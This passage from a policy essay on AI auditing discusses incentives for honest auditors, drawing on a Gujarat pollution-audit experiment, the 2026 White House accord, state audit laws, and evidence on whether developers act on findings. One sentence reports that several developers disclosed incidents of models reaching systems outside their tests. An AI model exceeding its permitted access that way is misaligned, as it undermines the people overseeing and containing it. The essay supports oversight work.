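The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to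 0.11, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Honest audits probably had the most effect on the dirtiest plants because those plants were the most likely to face severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

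Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. In the example of the chatbot auditor, back-checks that raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 20% would only make dishonesty as costly as honesty. Random assignment and central payment would remove most of the $1 million cost of honesty, so even a small risk of exposure would be enough to make dishonesty cost more.

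Duflo and colleagues very tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The reform should carry over best to simple AI products with many deployers, such as hiring tools. A city could assign auditors to employers, charge each employer a standard fee and have a second team recalculate a random fifth of the impact ratios from the original records. The second team would also have to check where those records came from, because a ratio calculated from test data is meaningless even if the arithmetic is correct. A city with hundreds of employers to audit could test the system by introducing it for a random half of them, as Gujarat did.

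Back-checks are harder where the criteria are vague. Two teams that measure emissions from the same chimney should get about the same reading, but two honest auditors can disagree about whether a video app has done enough for teenagers' mental health. Paying them to agree could make matters worse, because each would try to guess the other's opinion instead of forming one. A regulator could still back-check the repeatable parts of the audit, such as tests with teenage accounts, survey results and the analysis of an experiment.

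AI products also change faster than boilers, so a back-check ten days later may test a different version of a chatbot. The company would need to keep the audited version available. Unannounced checks are valuable for the same reason as in Gujarat, where plants knew each audit date in advance and could have run more cleanly that day. A company that knows when and how an auditor will test its chatbot could also prepare.

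There are only a handful of frontier developers to audit and few qualified auditors, and each audit takes weeks or months. Reassigning auditors every year would waste much of what they had learned about a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. A public body could choose the auditor for three or four years and let the company object only on stated grounds, such as the auditor's work for a competitor. With so few audits, it would also make sense to back-check part of every one, because random selection could easily miss a firm that does only one or two. If a regulator randomly picks a fifth of all audits to check, it has an 89% chance of picking at least one from a firm that does ten a year, but only a 20% chance of checking a firm with a single large client.

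Paying auditors centrally requires a fund, and the obvious way to raise it is a levy on the companies. The companies still bear the cost, but they can no longer reward or punish a particular auditor. Auditors can also refuse payment, as METR did at Anthropic, but they then depend on donors and on the company inviting them back. Needing that invitation gives them a reason to be agreeable.

The largest obstacle is probably enforcement. Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory, and pollution fell mainly at the plants that had reason to fear closure. The New York City department responsible for enforcing the city's hiring law rarely looked for violations, and nobody can fine a company for breaking a purely voluntary commitment. Where enforcement is weak or absent, better incentives for auditors might make reports more accurate without improving the products.

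### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement on frontier models. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats
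- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on time and still have no findings a year later.

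The accord's safeguards address whether models are dangerous or escape control, but not whether ordinary users become lonelier, less skilled or worse informed. Control is a current concern because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests. The auditor's findings go to the board, and none of the four layers includes a public report.

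In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) gives the most detailed criticism of the accord's audits, objecting that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells audits and provides the kind of accredited assurance the article recommends, so stricter qualifications would probably bring it business.

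The objection is still sound. One company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and finish in three weeks. Another could give a team with no ties to it full access for a year. Both would have kept their promise, but their audits might be several of Brundage and colleagues' Assurance Levels apart. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. These requirements would help, but the company would still choose and pay its auditor. Experience in Gujarat suggests that certificates and rotation rules can't make up for that.

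Desai also points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine records and controls, but neither skill qualifies someone to audit everything. An audit of effects on users would also need people who can design surveys and run experiments. Without them, a team of security engineers and accountants could easily approve a well-being study with a badly chosen comparison group.

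There is still a reasonable case for voluntary steps. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, defended the accord as a statement of principles that "sets forth expectations". Voluntary audits can start quickly, and the deadline for hiring auditors came only three months after the signing. They also let companies and auditors find out which checks are practical before lawmakers make any compulsory. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Public deadlines help too, because journalists can ask on 1 January who has hired an auditor.

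Trump called the accord "morally binding" and argued that companies would police one another because their businesses are at stake. His argument seems more plausible for a spectacular failure, which could damage the whole industry, than for slow harm to users, which competitors may also be causing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises part of the deal as "police yourselves". As far as outsiders could tell, companies kept their voluntary 2023 White House commitments very unevenly. The accord is most useful as a trial of audit methods, which would require someone to publish what the auditors did.

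### State laws in Illinois, California and Virginia

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the state House 110 to 0, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that the state attorney general enforces it.

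These developers must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, much as they must under California's SB 53. The Act adds a yearly audit of whether they comply with its requirements for the framework. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for audits, a year after the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor.

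According to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state. The ban on financial interests rules out an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but an auditor who hopes to be paid for next year's audit can have much the same incentive.

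California and Virginia have started by focusing on who does the audits. California's SB 813 provides for a state agency to bring together working groups to write standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", the outside bodies that would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent verification organisations and to recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. This account comes from the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation and testified at hearings on the California bills.

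| Instrument | Who can be an auditor | What they audit | What the public gets | Effects on ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, with no definition | Whether the company's safety controls work | No report required | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | A third party with no financial interest in the developer | Compliance with the rules on safety frameworks | A summary and a redacted report | Not covered, apart from catastrophes |
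| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditors; working groups will write standards | Depends on the standards and on other laws | A registry of auditors | Depends on the standards |
| Virginia HB 797 | Undecided; the commission will recommend licensing rules | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

A registry like California's can cover people who audit hiring tools as well as those who audit frontier models, which is an advantage over a rule written for one kind of audit. It also lets a state remove bad auditors, provided someone checks their work. The main danger is that it could keep out useful critics. If the state interpreted "AI audit" to include unpaid investigations, journalists and academics might need permission to do work like ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

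The working groups could still add effects on users to their standards, which is probably the best opportunity in any of the four states' or the federal arrangements. For example, they could require an auditor of a companion chatbot to check how the company measured loneliness and what it compared the result with. The Center for Democracy & Technology warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This could happen if a state-approved auditor's favourable report on a company's paperwork reassured parents about effects that nobody had examined.

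### Whether companies act on findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for evidence that frontier developers respond to outside findings. The researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. They kept the 211 that reported a bad result for an identifiable model or developer and might count as a safety hazard under developers' published policies. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the team had set in advance.

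The team found no adequate public response for 154 of the 179 (86%). To count, a response had to be a specific step in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Governments did little better, with the team finding some use of the findings in policy for 40 of the 211 and binding action in only one case.

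The definition leaves out private fixes. A company might repair a fault without announcing it, to avoid showing attackers where to look or giving lawyers evidence that the product was unsafe. It might announce a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator, or fix the problem in its next model along with many others. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Companies also had less time to respond to the most recent findings, which were only about three months old when the study came out.

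The study therefore concludes only that there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. It can't show that companies ignored 86% of the findings. The limited evidence is itself a serious problem, because customers can't tell a company that quietly fixes its faults from one that does nothing. The findings also concern safety hazards in frontier models, so they are only indirect evidence about how companies would respond to an audit of users' well-being.

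In 2018, the Gender Shades study tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original study hadn't named.

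| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies improved a great deal, and the two unnamed ones, Amazon and Kairos, did worse than any of them on the second test. This fits the idea that publicly naming a company pressures it to act. But the named companies weren't a random sample, and without an earlier test of Amazon and Kairos, we can't know how much those two had improved without being named. The named companies also knew which kind of test to expect, so some of their gain may not have carried over to other photographs.

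Raji and Buolamwini could measure the error rate again without needing the companies to admit anything. Retesting the Belfer Center's 154 findings would similarly detect private fixes, at least where the evaluators had kept their tests and still had access to the product. Face analysis was also an easy case because it had a single clear measure, competitors to compare, and a fault that engineers knew how to reduce. Audits of a chatbot's effect on loneliness don't have any of these advantages yet.

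### What an audit regime should record about itself

A regulator could learn much more about whether audits work by keeping a register of findings. Each entry would give the date of the finding, the company's reply, the fix and the result of a retest. The register for an imaginary chatbot might include these three entries.

| Finding | Days to first reply | Days to fix, according to the company | Retest | Found in an earlier audit |
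|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives calorie targets to users who mention an eating disorder | 12 | 50 | 3 of 400 new test conversations, down from 24 of 400 | No |
| Fails to alert parents to conversations about self-harm | 20 | 90 | Misses 35% of cases, against 38% before | Yes |
| Security flaw that exposes other users' chats (details confidential) | 1 | 4 | The flaw no longer works | No |

The company describes all three faults as fixed, but the retest supports that claim for only two. The third entry shows how a regime could record a private fix by giving the regulator the details and publishing only the dates and the result.

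To show how quickly companies respond, the register should report the share of all findings fixed within a set time, such as 90 days, because an average of completed fixes leaves out the findings that are still open. Suppose an audit produces ten findings, and the company fixes four of them in 20, 30, 40 and 50 days. The other six are still open after 200 days. The average for completed fixes is 35 days, but only 40% of the findings were fixed within 90 days. Serious faults need shorter deadlines, and a reply that only acknowledges a finding shouldn't count as a fix.

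Someone other than the company should do the retest, and they should use new cases because the company may have trained the chatbot on the original 400 conversations. The auditor should also look for side effects, such as a chatbot that now refuses to discuss food at all. For an outcome such as loneliness, the retest may have to be another experiment, in which case the register would show the fix as unverified for months.

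Repeat findings show whether fixes last. The repeat rate should be a share of the findings rechecked, because an auditor finds old faults only by looking for them. If last year's audit had 20 findings, and this year's auditor rechecked five and found three again, the repeat rate is 60% (three of five), not 15% (three of 20). A regulator could randomly choose which findings to recheck, so that neither the company nor the auditor can avoid the awkward ones.

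If these numbers matter, companies will try to game them. They may press auditors to record fewer findings, or to word them so loosely that almost any change counts as a fix. The register should also cover the auditors, including how far their results differ from back-checks and how often clients leave them after a bad report. If an audit firm's clients keep moving to a more lenient competitor after critical audits, the regulator has a reason to start assigning auditors itself.

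Even a register of verified fixes covers only the faults that auditors looked for. In Gujarat, the researchers measured pollution both at plants that had filed reports and at plants that never had. Similarly, a chatbot regulator could survey a random sample of the public every year, including people who use products that no auditor has examined.
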